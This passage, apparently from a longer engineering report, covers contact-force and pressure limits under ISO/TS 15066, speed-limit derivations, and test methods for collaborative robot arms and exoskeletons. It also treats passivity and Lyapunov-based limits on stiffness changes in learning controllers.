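| Sudden loss of assistance | Tibia fracture after a shutdown | The wearer comes to rely on more help | Safe state for each part of the stride |
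| Unintended step | Faulty crutch sensors on an early Ekso | The controller learns to treat accidental movements as commands | Deliberate false triggers during testing |
| Skin damage | Five of ten people in a ReWalk study | Stronger assistance raises strap pressure | Skin checks; test at maximum assistance |
| Low blood pressure | 4 of 22 stroke patients using the HAL exoskeleton | The controller prolongs or intensifies exercise | Blood-pressure checks; rule for ending a session |
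| Broken part | Loose foot plates on Ekso | Loads exceed those in the durability test | Durability test at the highest reachable settings |
| Battery fire | Two ReWalk complaints | Higher power use means more frequent charging | Thermal tests; charging limits |
| Crushing by a robot arm | Finger amputations and fractures with stationary robots | The arm learns a path closer to the hands | Speed and force limits that learning cannot change |
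| Contact with a sharp tool | Few public records for collaborative arms | The arm learns a new way to present the tool | Covered tip; test in every reachable orientation |
| Another person's settings | One FDA report of incorrect settings | Learned values carry over to the next wearer | Reset and confirmation when the wearer changes |

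## Setting force and pressure limits for contact

The chair-building arm can pinch a hand even when every safeguard is working, so an integrator has to decide how hard the arm may press. Under power and force limiting (PFL), that limit depends on the part of the body. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 takes its limits unchanged from the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). These limits apply to the force and pressure on the body, so they are the same for any controller. But the speed limits that designers derive from them and the measurements that testers make depend heavily on how the robot moves.

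### Limits for clamping and impact

People tolerate more force in a brief impact (transient contact) than in clamping (quasi-static contact), so the specification generally allows twice as much force in the first half second as afterwards. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives limits of 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 newtons (about the weight of 14 kilograms) after that. The doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead and face, where designers should prevent contact.

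Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain how contact area determines whether the pressure limit or the force limit applies. For a small area, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the area. Above a certain area, the permitted force stays at the force limit. Designers rarely know what that area is, so they have to check both limits.

Zanella and colleagues suggest that a robot with two square centimetres of contact area may move twice as fast as one with a single square centimetre. This is true only while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. A designer who kept raising the speed for a large padded surface would eventually exceed the force limit.

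ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*). A screwdriver tip in the gripper is just as dangerous as a sharp point on the arm.

### How researchers found the limits

The pressure limits for clamping come from an experiment at the University of Mainz that ended in 2014. DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance, reports that it had 100 healthy participants aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. The researchers tested 29 points on each person's body in three rounds. At each point, a device called an algometer pushed a small probe against the skin with increasing force until the participant pressed a button to report pain.

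The force limits had a weaker basis. According to Behrens and colleagues, the committee estimated them from published literature and treated them as preliminary. The researchers ran experiments between 2015 and 2019 to replace these limits, testing 112 volunteers at 28 of the 29 points and collecting about 29,000 results.

To test clamping, Behrens and colleagues used an algometer that an operator cranked forward at one millimetre per second. For impacts, they used a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms, roughly the range of mass a collaborative arm has in a collision. They raised its speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 for the head, until the volunteer said an impact had hurt slightly. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles beforehand. A foam disc three centimetres across represented blunt contact, and a round-edged aluminium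 block 14 millimetres square represented a semi-sharp part. None of the tests caused even a slight injury.

The table compares the force limits (in newtons) in ISO/TS 15066 with those that Behrens and colleagues propose for blunt contact. The ISO impact values are twice the clamping values.

| Body part | Clamping, ISO | Clamping, Behrens and colleagues | Impact, ISO | Impact, Behrens and colleagues |
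|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 | 80 | 280 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 90 |
| Forearm muscle | 160 | 100 | 320 | 170 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 150 | 280 | 250 |
| Shin | 130 | 150 | 260 | 260 |

The two sets of limits agree well for the hand and shin, but the ISO limits for the trunk are about twice as high or more. The foam disc may explain part of the gap, because a smaller contact area causes pain at a lower force and a padded arm would spread the load more widely. But a gripper could easily touch someone over an area as small as the disc. The rule of doubling the limit for impacts matches the new limits better. For blunt contact, the new impact limits average 1.8 times the clamping limits, but the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.7.

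Behrens's group at the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg also disputes the Mainz pressure values. Behrens and Pliske tested 11 people with the same kind of probe and found similar forces but much lower pressures, especially on soft tissue. For clamping the palm of the non-dominant hand, the limit was 260 newtons per square centimetre in the Mainz data and 70 in the Magdeburg data. Behrens and colleagues also found an inconsistency in the Mainz results for the abdomen, which combine a pressure of 335 newtons per square centimetre with a force of only 36 newtons. Producing that pressure over one square centimetre would take about 335 newtons.

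In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men at 15 points and found pressures much closer to the Magdeburg values than to the Mainz ones. Without this support, the 11 people in the Magdeburg study would normally be too few to overturn the Mainz study of 100. The similar forces also suggest that the Mainz problem lay in measuring or processing pressure, not in the participants. An integrator who relies on a pressure limit, such as for the edge of a gripper, would do well to use the lower values even though the standard permits more.

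### Who was not tested

Behrens and colleagues accepted only people between 16 and 67, and physicians excluded anyone whose health might cause complications or bias the results. Park and colleagues tested only men, as did Han, Park and colleagues (2022), who recruited 40 healthy volunteers for *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*. The results give little basis for judging contact with a child, an 80-year-old or someone with osteoporosis. This matters more in a clinic or a home than in a factory. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a premature infant, whose head and airway would need separate evidence.

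Some body parts also lack data. The physicians in Magdeburg ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might affect nerves that control vital functions. Behrens and Pliske instead estimated its limits from the jaw muscle, arriving at 80 newtons for a blunt impact, while the 2022 article used the temple and arrived at 110 newtons. Pain thresholds can vary considerably within a small area, so Behrens and colleagues regard their limits as valid only for the exact points they tested.

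### Pain or injury as the criterion

ISO/TS 15066, for its pressure limits, and Behrens and colleagues both set the limit at the 75th percentile of the measured thresholds for the onset of pain. Three-quarters of participants had thresholds below that value, so if an arm pressed exactly as hard as the limit allows, about three in four people like the participants would feel at least slight pain.

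The main argument for using pain to set limits is that it normally comes before injury and researchers can measure it safely in volunteers. Zanella and colleagues note that accurate data on mild injuries are largely missing, because most injury research relies on corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. These sources can help establish the threshold for a skull fracture but not for bruising in a living person's forearm.

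Behrens and colleagues object that pain is a somewhat subjective measure, because emotional and neural factors affect it, and that limits low enough to prevent pain will make robots slow. Early studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that causes pain, and Behrens and colleagues call for a discussion about including slight injuries in future standards. However, they knew of only one pilot study that had examined the onset of injury in several people.

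KAN, the German occupational-safety body, raised a related objection in KANBrief (2014), arguing that standards should classify severity by the mechanical stress on the body rather than by the resulting pain. But the study it was reporting on found no physical quantity that would give useful limits for every kind of load and body part. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a needle and a foam ball, which can deliver the same energy even though only the needle causes sharp pain.

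The case for relaxing the ISO limits looks weak for the chest. A rough estimate of where injury begins is 330 newtons, three times the 110 newtons that Behrens and colleagues propose for an impact on the breastbone. The current ISO limit of 280 newtons is closer to that estimate than to the onset of pain. There may be more room to relax the limits for the hand, where the new data support the ISO values.

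### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's controller can limit speed more easily than the force of a future collision, so designers convert force limits into speed limits. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation, modeling the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the soft tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k.

The force is greatest when the tissue is most compressed. At that instant the robot and the body part move at the same speed, v*. Since momentum is conserved:

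m_R·v = (m_R + m_H)·v*

The kinetic energy before contact is ½·m_R·v², and at greatest compression it is ½·(m_R + m_H)·v*². Substituting v* gives the difference, which is the energy stored in the tissue:

ΔE = ½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it combines the effective masses of robot and body part. A spring compressed with force F stores F²/2k, so the speed at which the force just reaches its limit follows from setting the two energies equal:

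½·μ·v² = F²/2k

v = F / √(μ·k)

For an impact on the chest, the force limit is 280 newtons. The other constants appear in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, who reproduce the specification's table: the chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre, and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms, the reduced mass is 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kilograms, and the speed limit is:

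v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 metres per second

If the arm then learns to do the task with a heavier workpiece or in a different posture, and its effective mass rises to 15 kilograms, the reduced mass becomes 10.9 kilograms and the speed limit falls to about 0.54 metres per second. If the arm kept moving at 0.63 metres per second, it would strike the chest with about 327 newtons, 17 per cent over the limit.

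The same formula gives very different results for other contacts:

| Contact | Force limit (N) | Body stiffness (N/mm) | Body mass (kg) | Speed limit, 10 kg robot (m/s) | Speed limit, 15 kg robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Chest, clamped | 140 | 25 | Cannot move | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
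| Hand, clamped | 140 | 75 | Cannot move | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The clamped rows follow the advice of Zanella and colleagues. A trapped body part cannot recoil, so they apply the lower quasi-static limit and treat the body part's mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to the robot's mass. The specification itself changes only the force limit, not the formula.

These figures show a weakness in the conventional speed monitor that limited the screwdriver-passing arm to 250 millimetres per second. By this model, a 10-kilogram arm at that speed would press a trapped hand with up to 217 newtons. That is within the 280 newtons allowed for the first half second, but well over the 140-newton limit that Zanella and colleagues would apply. Against the face, the force would be about 120 newtons, nearly twice the limit. If the planner learned to pass tools higher, closer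 to a seated worker's face, the arm could exceed a contact limit while staying within its speed limit.

### How far to trust the formula

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the formula's speed limit severely conservative, partly because the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which robot and body do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that the assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks at greatest compression, before any bounce can affect it. Their argument holds for this model and removes one reason for relaxing the limit.

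The robot's effective mass is a more serious source of error. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a two-kilogram tool would count as 10 kilograms in every posture. But the mass a person feels depends on the joint angles and the direction of the impact, just as a door is easier to stop at its outer edge than near the hinge. Engineers can calculate this mass for each posture from a model of the arm.

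The simple estimate is often too high, which makes the robot move more slowly than it needs to, but Zanella and colleagues warn that it is too low in some postures. An integrator who tests a fixed path can check whether the arm passes through such a posture. An arm that learns new paths may reach one later, and the estimate would not change because the payload is the same.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose using impedance control to lower the effective mass in the direction of movement, so the arm can move faster and still meet the speed formula. They compared the method with conventional controllers in simulations of a simple three-joint arm and a Franka Emika Panda. Safety would then depend partly on the controller, because a software error could restore the full mass at a speed that is safe only for the reduced mass.

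The controller's reaction time also matters. In the collision model, the force peaks after a quarter of an oscillation, or (π/2)·√(μ/k) seconds. With a 10-kilogram arm, that is about 28 milliseconds for the chest but only 4 for the hand. A controller that runs 200 times a second might not complete one cycle before the force on a hand peaks. Unless measurements show otherwise, an assessor should use the arm's physical mass.

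The formula also leaves out the force of the motors, which can crush a hand however slowly the arm closes on it. Under impedance control with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, an arm reaches the hand's limit of 140 newtons when its target lies seven centimetres beyond the trapped hand. At 500 newtons per metre, the target must lie 28 centimetres beyond the hand to produce the same force. A controller that learns to be stiffer therefore needs a separate limit on force.

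### Measuring contact force and pressure

Because the formula is so simplified, integrators also measure real contacts. Sirris, a Belgian research centre for industry, explains that ISO/TS 15066 contained limits and calculation methods but no specific guidance on testing. Denmark proposed a document to provide this guidance, and ISO published it in 2023 as ISO/PAS 5672, which describes how to measure force and pressure in quasi-static and transient contacts.

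The tester puts a measuring device where the person's body would be and lets the robot run into it. A spring in the device imitates the stiffness of the body part, a soft pad imitates skin and flesh, and a sensor records the force over time. A pressure-sensitive film on the pad shows where the load is concentrated. The tester compares the peak force in the first half second with the transient limit, and the force that remains afterwards with the quasi-static limit.

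The springs in the measuring device do not always match the stiffness of the body region they represent, so testers have to convert the measured force (DGUV, 2022). In the collision model, force rises with the square root of stiffness. If a tester used a hand spring of 75 newtons per millimetre to represent a chest with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, the device would show about 1.7 times the correct force. A spring that is too soft would show too little force and could make a dangerous robot appear safe.

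The mass of the device also affects the contact force. In the experiments on soft robot skins, the moving device weighed 5.3 kilograms, while the specification assigns a hand a mass of 0.6 kilograms. A 10-kilogram arm would exert 280 newtons on the device at 0.55 metres per second, but it would have to move at 1.36 metres per second to exert the same force on a hand that is free to recoil. A pass with the heavier device is therefore cautious for a free hand, but it does not cover a hand trapped against a bench. The tester has to fix the device in place to test that case.

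### What remains valid when behaviour changes

An integrator who measured every likely contact on the day of installation would have good evidence for the motions the arm made that day. How much of that evidence survives learning depends on what it describes:

| Evidence | Valid after behaviour changes? | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Force and pressure limits for a body part | Yes, for the same group of people | Whether the arm can now reach other body parts |
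| Stiffness and mass of the body part | Yes, if the person can recoil as before | New places where the arm could trap someone |
| Calculated speed limit | Only for the same body part and up to the same robot mass | Payload, posture and direction of movement |
| Measured force | Only for the tested speed, posture, path and controller stiffness | Any combination that could produce more force |
| Measured pressure | Only for the tested tool and orientation as well | Edges and corners that now face the person |

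An integrator who reviews changes in a controller's behaviour separately might consider each one minor, but together they can push the contact force over the limit. If a controller learned to move 10 per cent faster and also used a posture that raised the effective mass from 10 to 15 kilograms, the force on the chest would rise by 28 per cent. A force that was 20 per cent below the limit before the changes would end up slightly above it.

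The integrator can test the worst case in advance to avoid repeating the measurements after every change. In the model, force always increases with speed and robot mass, so a test at the highest permitted speed with the heaviest payload in the least favourable posture covers all less severe combinations. Similarly, a clamping test can use the highest permitted controller stiffness. The results remain valid as long as something outside the learning software keeps the arm within the tested range.

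Tool geometry is harder to account for because no single number measures how dangerous a shape is. A gripper may have a broad face, two rounded edges and a bolt head, and the arm could learn to approach a person with any of them in front. The integrator has to test each surface that could touch someone, cover the worst ones, or prevent the arm from turning them towards the person.

The controller also needs a fixed boundary based on which body parts the robot can reach. If a chest-height path is safe at 0.63 metres per second, the integrator could let the controller learn freely below the worker's shoulders and require a much lower speed above them. Zanella and colleagues describe a more ambitious system in which cameras recognise the nearest body part and the robot adjusts its speed limit to match. They note that most industrial installations don't do this, partly because the technology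 is not reliable enough.

### Why these limits fit exoskeletons poorly

An exoskeleton strap would easily pass the clamping limits but could still injure the wearer. Song and Kang's hip exoskeleton applies up to 22 newton-metres. If its thigh cuff sits 30 centimetres below the hip joint, the cuff pushes with about 73 newtons at peak torque. Over a contact area of 100 square centimetres, the average pressure is 0.73 newtons per square centimetre. The Mainz limit for clamping the thigh is 250 newtons per square centimetre, over 300 times higher, and even the limit of 70 that Behrens and colleagues propose is almost 100 times higher.

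The comparison is misleading because the pain tests lasted only until the participant stopped them, while a wearer may keep a strap on for hours. Sustained pressure can damage skin by restricting its blood supply, even at levels that cause no pain at first. Pressure-sore researchers often use about 0.4 newtons per square centimetre as a rough reference, close to the blood pressure in the skin's smallest vessels. The hip cuff's pressure exceeds this value at peak torque. The cuff may still be harmless, because the motor pushes for only part of each stride and the skin can recover in between, but a tight strap adds constant pressure.

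The pain tests did not measure shear either, the force along the skin rather than into it. Behrens and colleagues used an algometer that sensed force in only one direction, so they could not examine whether shear contributes to pain. They thought forces perpendicular to the skin were most likely the main cause. That is plausible for a robot arm that bumps into someone, but an exoskeleton strap drags on the skin at every step, and shear makes it easier for pressure to cut off the blood supply.

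Misaligned joints are a major source of this dragging. Suppose the exoskeleton's knee joint is a distance d from the wearer's own. When both bend by an angle θ, the cuff and the leg move apart by:

s = 2·d·sin(θ/2)

With an offset of two centimetres and a bend of 60 degrees, s is also two centimetres. The strap has to slide that far or pull the skin and flesh with it. If the strap and tissue together resisted with five newtons per millimetre, the pull would reach 100 newtons, in addition to any force from the motor. This pull comes from the fit of the frame, so a better controller cannot remove it.

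The ISO limits also treat contact as occurring at one spot, whereas an exoskeleton is designed to send torque through the skeleton. A cuff 30 centimetres below the knee that pushes with 130 newtons, the ISO limit for clamping the lower leg, applies 39 newton-metres to the knee. Skin and muscle might tolerate that force well, but whether the knee and shinbone do depends on the leg's position, any stiffness or spasm, and bone strength.

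Pain cannot be used to set contact limits for the legs of someone who has lost feeling there after a spinal cord injury. A pain threshold is a conservative limit only if pain comes before injury, and this person has no threshold to measure. Their bones may also break under loads that would not hurt the healthy volunteers in Mainz or Magdeburg.

### What exoskeleton makers can limit instead

No standard gives exoskeleton makers an equivalent table for straps and joints, so they have to justify their own limits for the intended wearers. Energy limits work well for collisions but poorly for exoskeletons. The chest impact in the worked example stores about 1.6 joules in the tissue, whereas a hip exoskeleton that applied 22 newton-metres through half a radian (about 29 degrees) would deliver 11 joules in one useful push. A limit low enough for collisions would therefore stop the device from assisting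 at all. A strap that presses steadily without moving transfers no further energy, so an energy limit cannot restrict how long it presses.

Pagliarani and colleagues offer a more flexible method. They define a safety margin as one minus the ratio of actual to permitted force, so a positive value means the robot is within the limit. They suggest similar margins for pressure, compression and other quantities. A maker could calculate separate margins for a strap, a joint and the skin. The method helps organise the evidence, but the maker still has to find the permitted values.

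Research on pressure sores suggests limiting pressure and duration together, so that the permitted pressure falls as contact lasts longer. The permitted pressure should be lower still when there is shear, but a maker can't simply look up how much lower for a given strap and wearer. Limiting the causes of shear is more practical, by setting a maximum joint offset at each fitting and a maximum amount of sliding during a session. Skin checks after use can then show whether the limits were strict enough.

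Makers could scale an exoskeleton's joint torque to the torque the wearer's own joints produce, as Molinaro and colleagues did. But this scaling is meant to help people move and does not set an injury limit. It also cannot be applied to a paralysed leg, which produces no torque of its own. For such a leg, the maker needs a limit based on bone strength and range of motion, and a rule that excludes wearers whose bones are too weak to withstand torque at that limit.

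Zanella and colleagues add that robots should limit power, the rate at which they deliver energy, because a sudden release can be dangerous even when the total energy is small. An exoskeleton maker could apply this by limiting how quickly torque rises. Torque that builds over a fifth of a second gives the wearer time to adjust, but the same torque applied almost at once might cause a stumble.

| Load on the wearer | What to limit | Why a torque cap alone is not enough |
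|---|---|---|
| Strap pressure | Pressure and duration together | Longer pushes leave the skin less time to recover |
| Shear | Joint offset and sliding under the strap | A poor fit adds shear at the same torque |
| Torque on joints and bones | Torque for the wearer's bone strength, and range of motion | A torque that suits a healthy leg may break a fragile one |
| Sudden push | Rate at which torque rises | The same peak can arrive too fast for the wearer to adjust |

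How long a load lasts is especially important when the controller learns. If a hip controller learned to push for 40 per cent of each stride instead of 20, it would roughly double the average load the motor puts on the skin without raising the peak torque. A short test at maximum torque would not reveal the difference. The maker would need to cap the average load over an hour as well as the peak, and keep both caps where the learning software cannot change them.

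## Checking stability when the controller changes during contact

Contact limits cap how hard a robot may press, but meeting them does not show that the contact will settle. A robot and a person in contact form one mechanical system, which can oscillate or build up force even if the robot is stable on its own. Engineers therefore have to check separately that the combined system settles, a property called coupled stability.

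### Why a steady robot can shake in someone's hands

Suppose a worker guides an arm by its gripper. A force sensor measures the push, and software moves the arm as if it were a light mass with damping d. The response takes a short time T. With nobody touching it, the arm stands still. When the worker holds on, their own arm acts like a spring of stiffness k, and the robot responds to that spring's force slightly late. For short delays, the lateness cancels part of the damping:

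effective damping ≈ d − k·T

Suppose d is 20 newton-seconds per metre and T is 20 milliseconds. If the worker's relaxed arm has a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, the effective damping is 14 and any oscillation dies out. If the worker tenses and the stiffness rises to 1,500, the effective damping is −10 and the oscillation grows. A frightened worker is likely to grip harder, which makes the oscillation worse.

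Oscillations can appear when people stiffen their arms, and Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, mention an earlier controller built to suppress them. People also react with a delay. Healthy adults take about 120 milliseconds to respond to a loss of balance, according to Tagliaferri and Kang (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Parameters for Enhancing Gait Stability*. A person's intent may also differ from the robot's, and Cardona and colleagues warn that such a mismatch can compromise the stability of the pair.

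Engineers cannot test every grip and every reaction, so they look for a property of the robot alone that keeps contact stable with a wide range of people. They usually choose passivity, which means the robot never gives out more energy than was put in or stored. Two passive systems remain passive when joined. A person is not strictly passive, because muscles produce energy, and someone can always shake a robot on purpose, but a passive robot will not add to the shaking.

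### How stiffening adds energy

The virtual spring and damper of impedance control give a passive response when their settings are fixed and positive. Changing the stiffness can make the response non-passive. A spring of stiffness k stretched by a distance x stores ½kx². If a worker holds the arm 0.1 metres from its target at a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the virtual spring stores 1 joule. If the controller then raises the stiffness to 600 newtons per metre while the worker keeps still, the stored energy rises to 3 joules, and the motors can release 2 joules that the worker did not put in.

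Two joules would accelerate an arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms from rest to 0.89 metres per second. The collision formula used earlier for contact limits restricts such an arm to 0.84 metres per second when it hits the chest. One badly timed change of stiffness could therefore make the arm exceed the limit.

Repeated changes can do more damage. For accuracy, a controller might sensibly stiffen when the arm is far from its target and soften when it is near. Suppose the arm starts 0.1 metres from the target with 1 joule of stored energy. Stiffening raises this to 3 joules, and the arm swings back to the target, where softening removes no energy because the spring is not stretched. The arm then swings out to 0.17 metres on the other side, where stiffening triples the energy again, to 9 joules. A child pumps a swing in much the same way. Damping slows this growth and can prevent it,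 so the question is how much stiffening a given amount of damping can offset.

### The passivity condition

The answer comes from an energy account. For movement along one line with a constant mass M, stiffness K and damping D, the stored energy is:

S = ½·M·v² + ½·K·x²

Here x is the distance from the target and v is the rate at which that distance changes. Differentiating S and substituting the impedance relation gives:

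dS/dt = F·v − D·v² + ½·K̇·x²

F·v is the power that the person supplies, D·v² is the power that damping removes, and K̇ is the rate at which the stiffness rises. The stored energy never grows faster than the person supplies it if:

½·K̇·x² ≤ D·v²

With damping of 50 newton-seconds per metre, an arm moving at 0.2 metres per second loses energy at 2 watts. At 0.1 metres from the target, the stiffness may then rise by at most 400 newtons per metre each second. At that rate, the jump from 200 to 600 newtons per metre would take about a second. If the worker holds the arm still, its speed is zero and no increase in stiffness is allowed.

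In *Passive Variable Impedance for Shared Control*, Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026) pressed a real robot arm against a hard surface and, a second later, commanded a jump in stiffness. Their controller withheld the increase for about two seconds, until the arm moved again, and then introduced it gradually. This delay is a problem for tasks that require a firm push against something solid, because the arm stays soft when it needs to be stiff.

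The condition is also stricter than passivity requires. *Admittance Control Parameter Adaptation for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) points out that passivity depends on the energy balance over time, not the power at each instant. If damping has already removed several joules, the controller can return some of them later and the robot is still passive overall.

### Energy tanks and their cost

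An energy tank is a running account in software that keeps track of this credit. It works as follows:

1. The designer sets a starting balance, a minimum and a maximum.
2. In each control cycle, the software calculates the energy that damping has removed and adds it to the balance, up to the maximum.
3. When the controller requests a higher stiffness, the software calculates the cost, ½·ΔK·x², where ΔK is the increase.
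4. If the tank holds enough energy, the software allows the increase and deducts the cost. Otherwise it reduces or refuses the increase.

In the earlier example, raising the stiffness from 200 to 600 takes 2 joules. If the tank has only 1.5 joules available, the stiffness can rise only to 500.

A minimum energy level in the tank does not stop the controller from using all the energy above that minimum at once. *A Passivity-Based Variable Impedance Controller for Incremental Learning of Periodic Interactive Tasks* (2024) therefore adds a limit on how fast energy may leave the tank, and *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) also treats both limits as necessary. With a limit of 1 watt, the 2-joule increase would take two seconds.

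The main drawback is that the tank may run out of energy in the middle of a task. Dinc and colleagues tried a tank on a seven-joint arm whose desired stiffness jumped repeatedly between 400 and 600 newtons per metre. After about 15 seconds the tank held too little energy for the next increase, and the controller reduced the stiffness. An arm holding a workpiece would have become less precise at that point, and the worker could not have seen why.

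The size of the tank also affects safety. Mühlbauer and colleagues set the maximum at 1 joule, and the arm still made a fast movement at start-up because it could use the stored energy immediately. When a person later pushed the arm and drained the tank, the virtual spring switched on and off at high frequency. A larger tank would reduce this chattering but allow a larger sudden movement. Even 1 joule, fully converted into motion, would move 5 kilograms at more than 0.6 metres per second.

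In an impact test, Mühlbauer and colleagues measured 1.75 joules of excess energy without protection, 1.17 joules with the tank, and about 0.015 joules with each of their two methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tank because they measured excess energy against the moment-by-moment condition, which a tank is designed to relax. The start-up jump and the chattering are better reasons to be wary of tanks.

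The two methods proposed by Mühlbauer and colleagues store no energy. One limits how far the virtual spring stretches, and the other limits how fast the stiffness changes. With these methods, the robot stays still until a person moves it, which they consider a safety feature. Dinc and colleagues instead reduce the arm's virtual mass as the stiffness rises, so that the drop in kinetic energy offsets the energy added to the spring. Their arm followed the full stiffness pattern without an energy tank. But this can only help while the arm is moving relative to its target, because otherwise there is no kinetic energy to reduce.

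### What a passive robot can still do to someone

These guarantees depend on assumptions that an assessor should check against the real machine. Dinc and colleagues assume an accurate model of the arm and a known external force that acts only at the hand, so their proof does not cover a worker leaning on the robot's elbow. The mathematics also treats time as continuous, whereas software works in steps. Mühlbauer and colleagues ran their test arm at 8,000 cycles a second, and sensor noise still caused small violations of the condition. When they tried another established method, the steps contributed to jitter and about 1 joule of excess energy.

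A more serious gap is that x and v in the energy account describe movement relative to the target. The account covers everything the robot can do to the person if the target stays still, but a moving target can pull the arm into someone while the account still balances. Mühlbauer and colleagues explicitly treat the moving target as a second source of energy, alongside the person. An adaptive controller that learns where to move as well as how stiffly to hold therefore needs separate limits on its target, such as a maximum speed and a maximum distance from the person's hand.

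This gap is unavoidable for exoskeletons, because a strictly passive device could not assist its wearer for long. The hip exoskeleton in Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation*, delivered an average of about 36 watts of positive power across both legs. A manufacturer can show that the spring-like part of such a controller is passive, but has to justify the assistance in some other way.

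### Lyapunov conditions

A second kind of proof concerns whether the machine settles when left alone. The engineer looks for an energy-like quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that is zero when the machine is at rest on its target and positive everywhere else. If this quantity never rises, the machine cannot keep moving away from the target. If it keeps falling towards zero, the machine comes to rest at the target. Similarly, a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it stops at the bottom.

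Raising the stiffness while the machine is off target adds energy, much as making a bowl steeper lifts a ball that is partway up its side. The engineer has to find out how fast the stiffness can rise before it adds more energy than friction removes. The quantity used to check stability need not be physical energy, and a well-chosen alternative can show that a machine settles even if its physical energy rises at times.

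### An elbow exoskeleton that learns its stiffness

Ma and colleagues apply this method to an elbow exoskeleton. They first simulated a pair of arms driven by 126 muscle-tendon units. They then trained networks by trial and error to activate the muscles, using recorded human movements as a reference, while a simulated exoskeleton supplied none, half or all of the elbow's own torque. They trained a separate network for each combination of torque level, movement and body mass. With three torque levels, nine movements and three masses from 60 to 80 kilograms, this made 81 networks.

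The nine movements range from hand gestures to lifting and carrying. Full assistance is meant to reduce the work of the simulated muscles, and muscle activity differed significantly between assistance levels in seven of the nine movements. The exceptions were two gestures, an OK sign and a thumbs-down, which require little work from the elbow.

Ma and colleagues then trained a single network on the simulated data. It receives a written instruction, such as "lift a heavy box", and the recent angles and speeds of the exoskeleton's joint. It predicts the next elbow angle and the stiffness with which the device should hold to that angle. The mass and damping in the control law stay fixed.

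The safety limit applies to the predicted stiffness. Let e be the difference between the predicted and actual angle, w the rate at which e changes, and γ a positive constant that the designer chooses. The Lyapunov function is:

V = ½·M·(w + γ·e)² + ½·(K + γ·D − γ²·M)·e²

With no outside torque, its rate of change works out as:

dV/dt = (γ·M − D)·w² + (½·K̇ − γ·K)·e²

V cannot rise if neither bracket is positive, so γ must be at most D/M and K̇ at most 2·γ·K. Choosing the largest permitted γ gives the final rule:

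K̇ ≤ 2·(D/M)·K

The exoskeleton may soften instantly, but it may stiffen only up to a maximum rate, which grows with the current stiffness. If the network commands a faster increase, software slows it to that rate. At the maximum rate, both brackets are zero and V stays constant instead of falling, so a cautious designer would set the limit a little lower.

### Where the wearer drops out of the proof

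Ma and colleagues set the torque between wearer and exoskeleton to zero in their proof, although they describe the result as stability of the coupled system. The proof shows that the device settles by itself, but it does not cover a wearer who tenses, resists or has a spasm.

The robot arm from the earlier examples has a mass of 5 kilograms and damping of 50 newton-seconds per metre, and a worker is holding it 0.1 metres from its target. The Lyapunov rule would allow the stiffness to rise from 200 to 600 newtons per metre in about 55 milliseconds, which would triple the force on the worker's hand from 20 to 60 newtons. The moment-by-moment passivity condition would allow no increase. Both calculations are correct. The Lyapunov rule allows the increase on the assumption that the arm is free to move back to its target, which the worker is preventing.

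The rule can also be restrictive for heavier machines. Ma and colleagues based it on an older condition, which Dinc and colleagues tested in simulation with near-instant jumps in stiffness. The jumps violated the condition when the virtual mass exceeded 1.5 kilograms. Damping did not keep pace with mass in these simulations, so D/M fell as the mass rose, and the permitted rate fell with it. The stability proof does not cover jumps that violate the condition, but the robot would not necessarily become unstable.

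Ma and colleagues' rule is still useful because it removes one way a network can suddenly inject energy. For a person with a stiff or spastic arm, though, the maker would need evidence that accounts for the arm, either a passivity argument or tests across the range of stiffness that intended wearers can produce.

The physical trial does not fill this gap. The exoskeleton followed its predicted angles with an average error of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, across the nine tasks. The error was twice as large in a ten-minute test of lifting and carrying 10 kilograms, for which the paper mentions a single "subject". Energy use fell by 10.9 per cent compared with no exoskeleton, but the wearer also moved fewer boxes, 64 instead of 67. At a steady pace, the saving per box would be closer to 7 per cent. Ma and colleagues do not state whether the wearer was healthy or whether any adverse events occurred.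 They also did not run their network without the stiffness limit, so the trial can't show whether the limit made any difference.

### Stable control of the wrong movement
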